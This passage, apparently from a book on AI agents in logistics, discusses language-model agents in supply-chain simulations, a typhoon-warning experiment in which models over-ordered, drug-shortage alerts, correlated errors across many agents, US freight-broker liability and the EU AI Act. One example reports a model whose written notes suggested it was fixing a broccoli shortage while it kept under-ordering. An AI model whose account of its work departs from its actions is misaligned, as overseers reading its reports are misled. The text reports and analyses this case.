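GPT-6 Luna, one of Amar's three models, came last, with an average loss of $8,667. GPT-6 Astra came first, with a profit of $7,749. A small model can therefore perform much worse than a stronger one from the same company. But a fixed buying rule earned $6,412, and only three of the 16 models beat it on average. None beat it in every run. A more elaborate written strategy earned $10,795.

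The strong models often described a problem correctly and then failed to act on it. After seven days without broccoli, GPT-6 Astra noted the shortage and planned a modest increase. But it kept ordering too little, and broccoli was out of stock on nine of the next ten days. A buyer who read only the model's notes would have thought it was fixing the shortage. Across nine models, Bansal and colleagues found 136 cases in which a model had written down a demand forecast. In 107 of them, the model stocked less than 60 per cent of that forecast.

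Stronger models also vary between runs. *Business Arena* (2026) ran each model ten times in a simulated marketplace, and 35 per cent of the variation in scores was between runs of the same model. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average score but finished one run with less money than it started with, which most of the other leading models never did.

### From four firms to a real one

The simulated chains leave out much that would steady a real one. A real wholesaler can phone a shop and ask why its order has tripled. Real factories also supply many customers, whose random variations in orders partly cancel out, an effect that a chain with only one shop can't show. If 100 shops each order an average of 8 cases a week with a standard deviation of 5, and their variations are independent, the factory receives an average of 800 cases with a standard deviation of 50, or about 6 per cent of the average.

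The errors don't cancel if the shops make the same mistake at the same time. If all 100 use the same model and it overreacts to the same news, the standard deviation could approach 500 cases. The Beer Game studies run each chain separately, so they don't measure how closely the errors of many buyers would match. A company that sells ordering agents to hundreds of shops could measure this by giving all the agents the same news in a simulation and adding up their orders.

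Real supply chains also have problems that the games leave out, such as unreliable lead times, substitute products and inaccurate stock records. The experiments are therefore more useful for finding faults than for predicting savings. If an agent overlooks its supply line when managing one product with a fixed delay, there is little reason to expect it to cope with 20,000 products and late ships.

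A company could also avoid much of the variation by having the model write an ordering rule instead of placing each order itself. *LLMs Can Design Near-Optimal OR Algorithms* (2026) tested this by giving GPT-5.6 Sol the same request several times. On problems with one firm and lost sales, the average costs of the resulting rules differed by less than 1.3 percentage points. For chains with several stages they differed by 6.8 points, so a company would still need to repeat the request. It could do this before any goods moved, by asking for ten rules, running them all on the same simulated demand and keeping the best.

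## Language-model agents and a typhoon warning

In most of the Beer Game tests, disruptions come without warning. Real buyers often hear of them days ahead, and a language model, unlike a formula, can read a written warning. In November 2026 Joo and colleagues tested whether this ability saves money. They used the simulated chain of retailer, wholesaler, importer and factory in which the retailer's cheapest target stock was 20.

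### Two days to prepare

The overseas factory ships to the importer through a port. In every run a typhoon approaches the port, and in half of the runs the port closes for three days.

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 | First warning: a 50 per cent chance that the port will close |
| 15 | Update: 70 per cent if the storm is heading for the port, 30 per cent if it is turning away |
| 16 | The port announces whether it will close |
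| 17–19 | If the port closes, no cargo gets through |
| 20 | The port reopens, with 12 units waiting |

The port can then release 5 units a day, one more than usual, so the queue takes 12 days to clear. Joo and colleagues based these settings on daily ship arrivals at 136 ports during 240 typhoons. When a typhoon passed within 400 kilometres of a port, traffic fell sharply 46 per cent of the time. Three days is a long closure in that data but a realistic one, since container terminals in Shanghai and Ningbo closed for about three days during Typhoon Dolphin in August 2026.

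The importer's goods take four days to arrive, so only orders placed by day 12 arrive before the port closes. The update on day 15 comes too late for the importer to build stock, but the importer can still respond by stopping orders.

A separate copy of one model ran each of the four firms. Each copy saw only its own firm's figures, but all the copies received the same warnings and the same goal, to minimize the total cost of the whole chain. Joo and colleagues tested two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and two OpenAI models, GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, all at low reasoning effort. Each model played 10 sequences of customer demand, both with and without the warnings. Without warnings, the agents heard about a closure only on day 16.

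The value of the warning is the average cost without it minus the average cost with it. The value is zero for a buyer who ignores every warning. A negative value means that the warning raised the chain's average cost.

### Six extra units

A proportionate response covers the expected shortfall. The importer normally receives 4 units a day, so a 50 per cent chance of losing three days' supply gives

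0.5 × 3 days × 4 units a day = 6 units

The importer raises its target from 20 to 26 units, and the other firms leave theirs alone because their supplies don't pass through the port. The increase becomes 8.4 units if the update raises the chance to 70 per cent, and 3.6 if it lowers the chance to 30 per cent.

Six units is the average of a 12-unit shortfall and no shortfall, so it never matches the actual shortfall. Joo and colleagues tested the order-up-to policy with different amounts of extra stock on 1,000 demand sequences. Half the proportionate amount worked best, lowering the average cost by 6.3, or about 1 per cent. The full proportionate amount had almost no effect on the average cost, and four times that amount raised it by 110.9.

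The full amount does poorly because extra stock is expensive even when the storm hits. In runs where the 70 per cent warning came true, the extra stock saved 41.9 in backlog costs at the three firms nearest the customer. But it added 16.0 in storage costs there and 13.4 in costs at the factory, which couldn't fill the larger orders at once. The net gain was 12.5. When the port stayed open after the same warning, the chain lost 18.0.

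### When every firm stocks up

Suppose the wholesaler and the retailer also each want 6 extra units on day 11. An order takes two days to reach the supplier, and each firm places its own extra order and passes on its customer's. The importer then has to handle three lots of 6 units.

| Extra stock for | Importer has to ship it | Importer's own order for it reaches the port |
|---|---|---|
| Importer | (keeps it) | Day 15 |
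| Wholesaler | Day 13 | Day 17, port closed |
| Retailer | Day 15 | Day 19, port closed |

Before the closure, the importer receives 6 extra units but owes an extra 12, so it starts the storm 6 units worse off than if nobody had reacted. The chain then pays to store shampoo at the shop and pays for a backlog at the importer.

The simulation shows the same shift. When all four firms made the proportionate response and the 70 per cent warning came true, the retailer's backlog fell from 65.7 to 38.0 unit-days (one unit owed for one day), but the importer's rose from 107.9 to 146.6. Including the extra storage, the run cost 77.6 more than it would have without a warning. When every firm added extra stock, none of the amounts Joo and colleagues tested lowered the average cost.

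### What the four models did

When the update raised the chance to 70 per cent, the formula with the proportionate response ordered 14 extra units across the chain between days 11 and 15. The importer ordered 8 of them, and the factory made 6 more to replace what it shipped. The table compares each model's extra orders with those 14 units.

| Model | Extra units ordered | Multiple of proportionate response | Average cost added by the warning | Sequences where the warning raised cost | p-value |
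|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 12.5 | 0.89 | 17.0 | 5 of 10 | 0.56 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 25.7 | 1.84 | 26.3 | 7 of 10 | 0.19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46.8 | 3.34 | 61.9 | 10 of 10 | 0.002 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 33.1 | 2.36 | 169.4 | 10 of 10 | 0.002 |

Terra reacted about proportionately, and its retailer and wholesaler ordered almost nothing extra. In the other three chains, the retailers and wholesalers stocked up too, although every prompt showed where the port was.

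The p-value is the chance of a result at least this lopsided if the warning made no difference. The losses for Opus and Sonnet are statistically significant, and 0.002 is the lowest p-value this test can give with 10 sequences. The losses for Terra and Sol could be due to chance. Sol did significantly worse than the best version of the formula (p = 0.027), but Terra did not. As a share of each chain's normal cost, the warning added about 3 per cent for Terra, 4 for Sol, 7 for Opus and 16 for Sonnet.

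No model's chain measurably gained from the warning, even when the port closed. When the 70 per cent warning came true, it added 10.1 to Terra's cost, 5.6 to Sol's, 67.9 to Opus's and 204.0 to Sonnet's, while the formula with the proportionate response saved 25.3. This is weaker evidence against Terra and Sol than it seems, because 10 sequences are too few to reliably detect a gain as small as the formula's, which averaged about 1 per cent and became clear only over 1,000 sequences.

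Opus and Sonnet had little to gain from responding to the warning, because they held so much stock in normal weather. Without a warning, the closure added only 15.0 to the Opus chain's cost and 14.0 to Sonnet's, compared with 55.1 for the formula. A closure happens half the time, so a response that removed all of its harm would have saved Sonnet about 7 a run, but Sonnet's actual response cost 169.4.

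### Why Sonnet lost more than Opus

Opus ordered more extra stock than Sonnet during the warning but lost much less, so the amount of extra stock can't fully explain the losses. Joo and colleagues calculated that if the formula over-ordered by as much as Sonnet did, it would lose 23 to 37, depending on which firms held the stock, far below 169.4.

Timing explains part of the difference. Opus placed 38 per cent of its extra orders on days 11 and 12, when they could still arrive, compared with 27 per cent for Sonnet. Over days 16 to 19, the Opus chain ordered 12 fewer units than it did in the same closure without a warning, while the Sonnet chain ordered about 31 more. Orders placed then couldn't get through the port until it reopened, and they lengthened the queue. The Sonnet wholesaler also kept drawing stock from an importer that couldn't replace it, and the importer's backlog tripled.

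Sonnet also came closest to ignoring goods already on order, the mistake behind the careless buyer's 40 extra cases of beer. Joo and colleagues estimated how strongly each agent's orders responded to goods on order and to stock on the shelf. Opus gave goods on order 52 to 84 per cent of the weight it gave to shelf stock, depending on the firm. Sonnet gave them 27 per cent at most, and at two firms it ordered more when more was already on the way.

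Each of these orders would probably have passed a buyer's review. On day 11 a Sonnet retailer explained that it was "ordering slightly above the mean demand of 4 to build a small buffer", which is a sensible reason for a single order. The Sonnet retailer ordered about one extra unit a day for five days, so a rule that flags orders of twice the usual size would rarely have gone off. A running total of extra units ordered since the first warning would show the problem.

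Stopping the extra orders was also difficult. After the update that the storm was turning away, the formula ordered 1.9 units less than normal that day, but Sonnet still ordered 5.4 more than normal. Most of the extra stock was already on its way by then, and nobody could cancel it.

Joo and colleagues removed some chance from the comparison by reusing an agent's recorded answer whenever two runs gave it exactly the same prompt, so the runs with and without a warning were identical until the first warning appeared. After that, they asked each model only once per decision, and Amar's reruns show how misleading a single set of games can be. I trust the gap between Terra and Sonnet, which held on all 10 sequences, but not the one between Terra and Sol.

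Nobody has tested these models on the same storm with more reasoning effort or a different prompt. Over-reaction may also depend on the task. Joo and colleagues note that models often chose too low an alert level when answering questions from *CyPortQA* (2025), a benchmark about cyclone forecasts and port operations. Those models gave a single answer to each question, whereas an ordering agent can order a little more every day.

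### Early alerts about drug shortages

Storms cause drug shortages too. In 2024 Hurricane Helene damaged a large plant in North Carolina and caused widespread shortages of intravenous fluids, according to the US Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2025). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes alerts about such shortages, and buyers may respond by hoarding.

*ShortageSim* (Cui, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) simulates drug shortages with language-model agents playing the FDA, two to ten manufacturers and a single group that buys for many hospitals. In each three-month round, a manufacturer may lose part of its capacity, and the FDA agent decides whether to publish an alert. The other manufacturers decide whether to pay for more capacity, which is ready a round later, and the buyer decides how much to order. The manufacturers can't see one another's capacity, and the buyer can't see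 how long a disruption will last.

Cui and colleagues compared two alert policies on 40 cases based on real shortages. The FDA agent either published an alert only after a shortage was confirmed or warned as soon as it saw signs of trouble. Early warnings raised the buyer's average stockpiling from 7.7 to 16.9 per cent, while total supply hardly changed. The manufacturers held back because they couldn't tell whether demand would last. The buyer had less reason to hold back, because each unit in storage cost it 0.1 and each unit patients went without cost it 1.1.

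The buyer's instructions probably produced some of this result. They described stockpiling as costly and called for it only after a credible signal, such as an FDA alert, so an agent that bought more stock when it received more alerts was following its instructions. Joo and colleagues' prompt contained no advice about stockpiling, so their study is better evidence of what the models do without such advice.

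Alerts did help in 11 other cases, where a manufacturer had stopped making a drug and the shortage was real. Simulated shortages lasted 4.5 per cent longer than the real ones when the FDA agent could publish alerts, and 19.1 per cent longer when it couldn't. For an average shortage of about 18 months, that is a difference of roughly two and a half months. These runs used GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

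### Many firms, one warning

Neither simulation includes many buyers competing for the same goods. The port in the typhoon study carries one chain's cargo, and the drug study has one buyer. No study here has tested what would happen if hundreds of firms gave the same warning to similar agents, so any claim about that is an inference.

An order that is proportionate for one importer can be too large when 100 importers place it together. Suppose 100 importers share a port that normally handles 400 units a day and can handle 500. On day 11 each reads the 50 per cent warning and orders the proportionate 6 extra units. The 600 extra units arrive on day 15, but the port can handle only 200 of them before it closes. The other 400 join the 1,200 units that arrive during the closure, and the queue takes 16 days to clear instead of 12. If each importer ordered 12 extra units, it would take 22 days.

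People would also cause this queue if they all used the same formula. People also hoard, and in a survey described in UChicago Medicine's *Drug shortages*, more than 80 per cent of hospital pharmacists reported hoarding in response to shortages. Language models might make the problem worse by reacting more alike than people do.

Some evidence suggests that the agents would at least make similar errors in judging events. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), the forecasting errors of agents running the same model had a correlation of 0.68. Ten such agents are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters (10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.68)). Using models from different companies may not help much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The same formula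 gives about 1.2 independent forecasters for the three together.

The closest test in freight is *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), in which 50 shipper agents chose among 20 carriers every day for 30 days. On the first day, 14 to 37 of the agents had the same first choice, far more than that carrier could serve. GPT, Claude and Gemini agents all had the same favourite when given the same set of carriers. The agents gradually spread out as the favourite's price rose and it turned loads away, but the average price shippers paid nearly doubled over the month.

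The typhoon study also provides evidence on the other side, because all four models read the same probabilities, yet their extra orders ranged from 0.89 to 3.34 times the proportionate response. If importers used a mixture of these models, some would over-order much less than others. The risk is greatest if most importers use the same model and that model over-reacts. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that relying on a single algorithm is less harmful than critics suppose. But they mainly discuss fields such as hiring and lending, where one firm's decision doesn't usually delay another firm's goods.

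Telling the agents that others will react the same way might not be enough. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) studied games in which language models kept making similar choices even when the rules rewarded different ones, while people varied their choices.

Suppliers and regulators can limit over-ordering without changing the agents. US drug distributors use allocation programmes to share out scarce products, according to *Understanding Demand Driven Drug Shortages* (2025) by HDA, the distributors' trade association. If a distributor fills half of every order, a hospital that needs 100 units has a reason to order 200. Basing each hospital's share on its past purchases removes that reason. *State of the European Union's early notification obligation for drug shortages* accepts that early notice can trigger hoarding but still favours it, because it gives authorities time to import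 substitutes and save stocks for the patients who most need them. Finland has at times limited excessive buying by wholesalers and pharmacies.

Better information might also help. When Ezaki and colleagues showed agents how much capacity each carrier had left that day, the three most popular carriers' share of first choices fell from 46 to 29 per cent, and shippers' average gain from each load doubled. Running the shippers' agents on a mixture of GPT, Claude and Gemini lowered the share only to 41 per cent, which could be chance. A port could similarly publish the length of its queue, but an importer with only one port can't switch ports the way a shipper can switch carriers, so this would help only if the importer's agent responded by ordering less.

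## Freight brokers sued for choosing an unsafe carrier

In Ezaki and colleagues' simulation, a shipper's agent that picked a poor carrier overpaid or had its load refused. In practice, a poor choice can also lead to a crash that injures people unconnected to the shipment. Brokers arrange transport for about a third of US freight, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II, LLC* (2026). The decision lets people hurt in crashes sue a broker for hiring an unsafe carrier. It came as the largest broker was handing much of its work to AI agents.

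### The crash on Interstate 70

In 2017 a truck loaded with plastic pots veered off course and hit Shawn Montgomery's tractor-trailer, which was stopped on the shoulder of Interstate 70 in Illinois, according to FreightWaves' *C.H. Robinson Is Removing Carriers Based on Safety Scores* (2026). Montgomery lost a leg. Yosniel Varela-Mojena was driving the truck for the carrier Caribe Transport II, and C.H. Robinson, the largest US freight broker, had arranged the shipment.

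Montgomery sued all three. He accused the broker of negligent hiring, under the rule that a company must take reasonable care when it chooses a contractor for work that could physically hurt people. Caribe had a "conditional" safety rating, which FMCSA gives to carriers that may keep operating despite inadequate safety controls. The agency had allegedly found problems with Caribe's driver qualifications, working hours, maintenance and crash rate. Montgomery's lawyers also say that police had cited the driver for careless driving in another crash months earlier, and that Caribe had at least three crashes in about five months (MPR News' *Supreme Court revives suit against major logistics company* (2026)).

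C.H. Robinson replied that federal law barred the claim even if it had chosen the carrier carelessly. In 1994 Congress deregulated trucking prices and stopped states from enforcing laws "related to a price, route, or service" of a carrier. It extended the ban to brokers a year later. Negligence is a matter of state law, so a broker could argue that a suit over its choice of carrier would enforce a state law related to its service. The trial court and the appeals court agreed with C.H. Robinson, although two other appeals courts had allowed such suits.

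But the 1994 law has an exception that preserves each state's authority over safety "with respect to motor vehicles". On May 14, 2026, all nine justices held that the exception covers Montgomery's claim. Both sides accepted that negligence law is one way states regulate safety. Justice Amy Coney Barrett read "with respect to" as "concerning", and reasoned that a duty to choose a carrier carefully concerns the trucks that will carry the goods.

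C.H. Robinson's best counter-argument was that a separate section of the statute, covering trips within a single state, has no safety exception. Someone hit by a truck on an interstate trip can therefore sue the broker, but someone hit by a truck on a trip within Illinois cannot. Barrett had no explanation for this difference and wrote, "Better to live with the mystery than to rewrite the statute."

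Justice Brett Kavanaugh, joined by Justice Samuel Alito, thought the case was closer. Congress requires carriers, but not brokers, to have insurance, which suggests that it did not expect people to sue brokers. He was persuaded by the lack of other oversight of brokers. FMCSA requires a broker to use a registered carrier but sets no other safety standard for the choice. Kavanaugh doubted that Congress had meant to leave brokers in a "black hole" in an industry whose crashes killed about 5,000 people in 2022.

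Kavanaugh also tried to limit the consequences. A broker that acts reasonably and hires reputable carriers should win in court, and Montgomery's own lawyer had said that a broker would be fine if it was "asking the hard questions of the carrier". A claimant must also show that the broker's careless choice of carrier caused the injury. Kavanaugh conceded that lawsuits are unpredictable and that even brokers who win will pay for lawyers and insurance.

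The Court did not decide whether C.H. Robinson was careless. Nine years after the crash, the case went back to the lower courts, where Montgomery still has to prove that the company was careless.

### A $604 million verdict

A Texas jury soon considered a different crash, in which a truck owned by a carrier called Lupus Superior ran into stopped traffic on Interstate 20 in Mississippi in March 2021, killing three people in other vehicles. Lockridge (2026) reported in *$604 Million Verdict Tests Broker Liability After Supreme Court Ruling* that the jury found the driver, the carrier and C.H. Robinson negligent and held C.H. Robinson responsible for the largest share of the damages.

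C.H. Robinson pointed out that Lupus Superior had a Satisfactory rating, the best FMCSA gives. The claimants' lawyers said that federal regulators had flagged the carrier for unsafe driving, and that the driver had told both his employer and C.H. Robinson that he was too ill to continue. A Dallas County judge later confirmed the verdict, according to Law360's *Transpo Tracker*. C.H. Robinson denies negligence and has said it will appeal, so the award may be reduced or overturned. But if the jury's finding stands, a good federal rating doesn't by itself prove reasonable care.

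### How a load gets its carrier

C.H. Robinson handles 37 million shipments a year, has 450,000 contract carriers and says hundreds of AI agents perform its shipping tasks "autonomously" (C.H. Robinson, 2026). When a shipper emails for a price, an agent replies in about half a minute. Employees used to answer about 60 per cent of these requests and could take 20 minutes, whereas the agent answers all of them, according to Fortune's *AI is handling 100% of C.H. Robinson's customer quotes* (2026). If the shipper accepts, another agent reads the order from an email and enters it in 90 seconds. Software also books the times for pickup and delivery.

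In FreightWaves' *C.H. Robinson deploys a suite of AI agents into Navisphere*, the company's technology chief describes how it finds a carrier to haul a load. An agent keeps a list of available trucks, and load-matching software uses it to choose the "best-fit carrier", which receives the offer.

According to slides that C.H. Robinson (2026) presented in May, its employees set the pricing strategy, give feedback on quotes, configure the software for orders and appointments, and handle exceptions such as a shipment that wasn't ready for pickup. The slides also list "carrier assignment agents", with no human step beside them. In *AI is powerful. Human expertise makes it matter*, the company's chief executive, Bozeman (2026), writes that solving customers' problems still requires human judgment, but doesn't name any decision that a person must approve.

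C.H. Robinson screens carriers before they can book. People presumably set the eligibility rules, and the software chooses among the carriers that pass. If staff see only exceptions, they are unlikely to notice a carrier with a mediocre safety record that accepts a low price and arrives on time.

The results C.H. Robinson (2026) publishes for its agents cover speed and punctuality. Shipments whose orders and appointments the software handled got to market 11 per cent faster on average and had 7 per cent better on-time pickup. Carriers booked loads that AI recommended to them four times faster.

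C.H. Robinson (2026) gives one safety figure, a single serious accident claim for every 500 million miles. At the round rate used earlier for human-driven trucks, 1.5 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, that distance would bring seven or eight fatal crashes. Either C.H. Robinson's carriers are several times safer than average, or most of their serious crashes never led to a claim that the company counted. Until May, injured people in many states had little reason to bring a claim against a broker, so the claim rate could rise even if driving stayed the same.

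### What the federal data cover

FMCSA rates a carrier only after investigating it. Federal rules in the eCFR bar carriers rated Unsatisfactory from operating. Land Line's *C.H. Robinson tightens carrier standards after Supreme Court loss* (2026) reports that about 94 per cent of the more than 2 million active interstate carriers have no rating. Nearly a quarter of the rest are rated Conditional or Unsatisfactory. Those figures imply that about 4.5 per cent of all carriers are rated Satisfactory, although the article gives 2 per cent.

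FMCSA also scores carriers in seven categories, including unsafe driving, vehicle maintenance and crashes, using the previous 24 months of records. A score is a percentile, so 65 in unsafe driving means a worse record than 65 per cent of comparable carriers. FMCSA considers stepping in when a carrier reaches 65 for unsafe driving, working hours or crashes. But the Government Accountability Office found that most carriers have too few inspections for a reliable score.

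Small fleets have this problem with crashes too. Take two invented carriers, each with six trucks that drive 100,000 miles a year. The careful one averages 0.6 crashes per million miles and the careless one 1.2. In two years each fleet drives 1.2 million miles, so the careful carrier averages 0.72 crashes and the careless one 1.44. The careful carrier has a 51 per cent chance of at least one crash in that time, and the careless one has a 24 per cent chance of none.

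### A hundred dollars cheaper

Suppose both carriers in the invented example want the same 1,000-mile load. The careful one asks for $2,000 and the careless one $1,900. A crash causes $500,000 of harm on average.

extra crashes = 0.6 ÷ 1,000,000 × 1,000 = 0.0006

extra expected harm = 0.0006 × $500,000 = $300

The cheaper truck saves the broker $100 and adds $300 of expected harm, most of which falls on other motorists and on the carrier's insurer.

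Now suppose the carrier is chosen by a model trained to minimise the price plus $200 for each late delivery, and both carriers are late 5 per cent of the time for ordinary reasons. A crash counts against a carrier only because it makes the load late. The careless carrier's extra crashes therefore add only 0.0006 × $200, or 12 cents, to its total, and the model chooses it because its total is still $99.88 lower.

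Over 10,000 such loads, the broker saves $1 million and the trucks have about six more crashes, which do $3 million of harm. A manager would see lower costs and unchanged punctuality. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because the model is already doing what it is scored on. Even adding the federal safety ratings to its inputs could make things worse. If carriers with poor records accept lower prices, as truckers have long complained, the model might learn to treat a Conditional rating as a sign of a bargain.

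The remedy is to include the expected cost of crashes in each carrier's score. If a crash costs $500,000, each crash per million miles in a carrier's crash rate should add $500 to the cost of a 1,000-mile load. The careless carrier then costs $2,500 and the careful one $2,300, so the model switches to the careful one. This works only as well as the estimates of crash rates, which are poor for small fleets.

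### Carriers that are not who they claim to be

All these checks depend on the company on the record being the one that sends the truck. A thief posing as a carrier may buy a dormant trucking company along with its registration, or break into a working carrier's account and change the phone number and email address. The thief then signs up with a broker under the carrier's name and passes the checks on rating, insurance and crash history, because the record is real.

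Some impostors steal the goods. Others pose as a broker, pass the load to a second carrier, collect the payment and never pay that carrier. This is called double brokering, and it puts a truck on the road that the original broker never checked. If that truck hits someone, the original broker's files will show that it carefully chose a different company.

Quick sign-up helps impostors, because a stolen identity only has to work until the load leaves the dock, and the real carrier may not notice for days. In response to the ruling, C.H. Robinson introduced a seven-day wait for newly registered carriers. That should stop a thief who has just registered a fake carrier, but one using the name of a long-established carrier would pass. A broker can do better by checking whether a carrier's contact details changed recently and, if so, calling the old number. The warehouse can compare the truck at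 the dock with the one on the booking. If brokers drop carriers with poor scores, the identity of a carrier with a clean record becomes more valuable to steal.

### Reasonable care when a model chose

In *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a party is negligent if the burden of a precaution is smaller than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. In the invented example, the precaution of hiring the careful carrier costs $100 and avoids $300 of expected harm, so skipping it is negligent if the broker could have known the difference between the carriers.

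Juries don't usually do this arithmetic, and how they would judge a choice made by a model is an open question. The Supreme Court had no reason to consider it in Montgomery's case. But negligence concerns the conduct of a person or company, unlike European product liability, which depends on whether a product was defective, so a broker couldn't expect to avoid liability by blaming its software. The claimant would look at what the broker told the model to optimise, which safety data it used, how it tested the results and what it did when carriers crashed.

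Automation makes it harder for a broker to argue that it could not have known a carrier was unsafe. Kavanaugh accepted that brokers may often be badly placed to judge a carrier's safety. A clerk covering 50 loads by phone might well have missed a Conditional rating. But software can check every rating before every booking for almost nothing, and a company that advertises more than 100 trillion data points will struggle to argue that it lacked information.

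A broker that applies the same written limits to every load has a clearer defence than one that relied on a dispatcher's hunch. But a flaw in the system also affects every load, so evidence from one trial could help claimants in many others.

The Texas claim about the sick driver raises a harder problem, because it concerns what a broker learns after the booking. C.H. Robinson's agents already question carriers about missing pickups. If a driver told such an agent that he was too ill to drive, the company would need a way to alert a person who could act. But a broker that closely supervises drivers looks more like their employer, and the claimants in Texas argued that C.H. Robinson had controlled enough of the trip to share responsibility for the crash. Commercial Carrier Journal's *Broker Liability Shifts After SCOTUS Ruling & $604M C.H. Robinson Verdict* (2026) describes this as a tightrope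 between overseeing carriers and controlling them. Passing on a message about illness seems to show much more care without adding much control.

### What a court would need to see

To judge the choice, a court would need the carrier's rating and scores from the day of the booking, because they change. It would also need the other carriers available, their prices, the score the model gave each one and the limits that ruled some of them out. Without the alternatives, nobody could tell whether a safer truck was available for $100 more. A claimant usually has to connect the crash to the weakness the broker should have noticed. If the carrier's record showed drivers exceeding their hours and the driver fell asleep, the connection is plain. The same record would have little to do with a crash in which a rested driver hit black ice.

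A decision log can preserve all this, but the broker must keep it for years. The Texas verdict came more than five years after the crash. If a broker retrained its model every six weeks, as Alibaba aims to do with its buying policy, it would have replaced the model about 46 times in that period. The broker would need to keep the old versions, or at least enough of the scores and settings to reconstruct the choice.

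The most useful record would be a test, run by the broker before anyone sued, that compared the crash rates of the carriers its software chose with those of the eligible carriers it passed over. If the rates were 1.2 and 0.6 per million miles, the broker would expect about 60 crashes against 30 after each group had driven 50 million miles, a gap very unlikely to be due to chance. Fifty million miles is 50,000 loads of 1,000 miles, which a large broker moves well within a year. The result could hurt the broker in court, so its lawyers might prefer that nobody ran the test. Courts could remove that incentive by treating the failure to test as a lack of care.

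### What liability does before a crash

Within three weeks of the ruling, C.H. Robinson stopped using carriers with Conditional ratings, raised the insurance it requires from the federal minimum of $750,000 to $1 million, and excluded carriers that its own metrics marked as high-risk. Carriers began receiving notices that their federal scores were too poor for the company's model. LaPara and Griffin (2026) report in *A Landmark Supreme Court Ruling Is Upending How America Moves Its Goods* that by August the company's shares had fallen nearly 30 per cent since it disclosed the Texas verdict, and that some brokers' insurance premiums were soaring.

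No inspector had ordered any of this, so negligence law was working as a form of assurance. How well it works depends on how often the broker expects to pay. In the invented example, the broker saves $100 by choosing the careless carrier and causes $300 of harm, so liability changes its choice only if it expects to bear more than a third of that harm. If courts made it pay in one crash out of ten, the expected cost would be $30, and the careless carrier would still be cheaper. A few enormous verdicts can raise the expected cost, but they make it very hard to predict.

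Liability also encourages brokers to make choices that look defensible, which may differ from safe ones. Suppose half of a broker's small carriers are like the careful one above and half like the careless one, and the broker drops every carrier that had a crash in the past two years. It would lose 51 per cent of the careful carriers and 76 per cent of the careless ones, nearly two-thirds of the total, but the average crash rate of its carriers would fall by only about 12 per cent. FreightWaves describes a carrier that said it had a clean violation record and still exceeded C.H. Robinson's threshold.

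C.H. Robinson says the carriers it notified haul less than 1 per cent of North American truckload volume. Those carriers can still work for other brokers or directly for shippers, because a Conditional rating doesn't bar them from operating. If they change customers, C.H. Robinson's record improves without making motorists on Interstate 70 any safer. Only FMCSA can stop a carrier from operating, and it has never rated most carriers.

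## Four logistics systems under European Union law

A company must get a driverless truck approved before selling it in the European Union, but it needs no approval to sell an agent that reorders a hospital's medicines. The rules differ because EU law classifies systems by their purpose.

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024 and amended in July 2026, puts its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two kinds of high-risk system. The first is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside check under other EU law. The second is a system whose intended purpose is on a closed list in Annex III of the Act.

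### The truck and the robot

Vehicle law governs the truck. Under Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, a manufacturer applies to a national authority for type approval, which covers every vehicle built to the same design. The rules cover goods vehicles that run on a predefined route between fixed points, so a terminal-to-terminal service like Aurora's could qualify. When adopted, the rules were meant for vehicles built in small numbers.

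The authority, or a testing body it appoints, examines the manufacturer's safety concept and audits its safety management. It tests the vehicles on a track and on roads, and checks whether the manufacturer's simulations are credible. After approval, the manufacturer must report on how the vehicles perform.

The regulation also suggests a target, which Aurora's top-level claim lacks, of one death per 10 million hours of driving, although a manufacturer can argue for a different measure. At 80 kilometres an hour, the target is equivalent to one death per 800 million kilometres, or about 0.2 deaths per 100 million miles. That is far below the 1.5 fatal crashes per 100 million miles assumed earlier for human-driven trucks in the United States.

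By the 3/N rule, showing this from road records would take 30 million hours of driving without a death, far more than any manufacturer could complete before launch. A European authority therefore relies on audits, tests and simulations, much as Aurora did, but the people who judge the evidence don't work for the manufacturer.

Type approval alone doesn't allow the truck on public roads, because member states control traffic. Germany, for example, also approves the area where a driverless vehicle may operate and requires a person to supervise it remotely.

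The EU and many other countries recognise vehicle approvals granted under United Nations rules. UN Regulation 157 covers lane-keeping systems that can ask a driver to take over, so it doesn't fit a truck with nobody aboard. In January 2026 a UN working party agreed a draft regulation for driving systems that need no driver, which requires a safety case, audited safety management and monitoring in service. The working party sent the draft to the UN's vehicle-rules forum for a vote scheduled for June. Countries have six months to object after the forum adopts a regulation, so this one could take effect around January 2027 at the earliest.

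The AI Act adds little to this for now. Only a few of its articles apply directly to high-risk AI in vehicles, and the Commission is supposed to write equivalent requirements into vehicle law over time. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the July amendments, moved machinery to the same arrangement. A warehouse robot therefore falls under the Machinery Regulation, and the Commission must write the AI Act's high-risk requirements into that regulation by August 2, 2028.

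### Software that hands out work

Annex III includes software that allocates tasks based on a worker's behaviour or personal traits, monitors or evaluates workers, or makes decisions about pay, promotion or dismissal. The entry covers platform workers and other self-employed people in a comparable position as well as employees.

Suppose a courier company's software offers each delivery to the nearest free driver. Driver A is 2 kilometres from the parcel and driver B is 3 kilometres away, so A gets the offer. The Commission's draft guidelines would generally not class this software as high-risk, because distance isn't a personal trait. The company then decides to favour reliable drivers, so it divides each distance by the share of offers the driver has accepted.

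driver A: 2 ÷ 0.60 = 3.33

driver B: 3 ÷ 0.95 = 3.16

The job goes to the lower score, so B now gets it. That one division would make the software high-risk, because the software would then allocate work based on how a driver has behaved.

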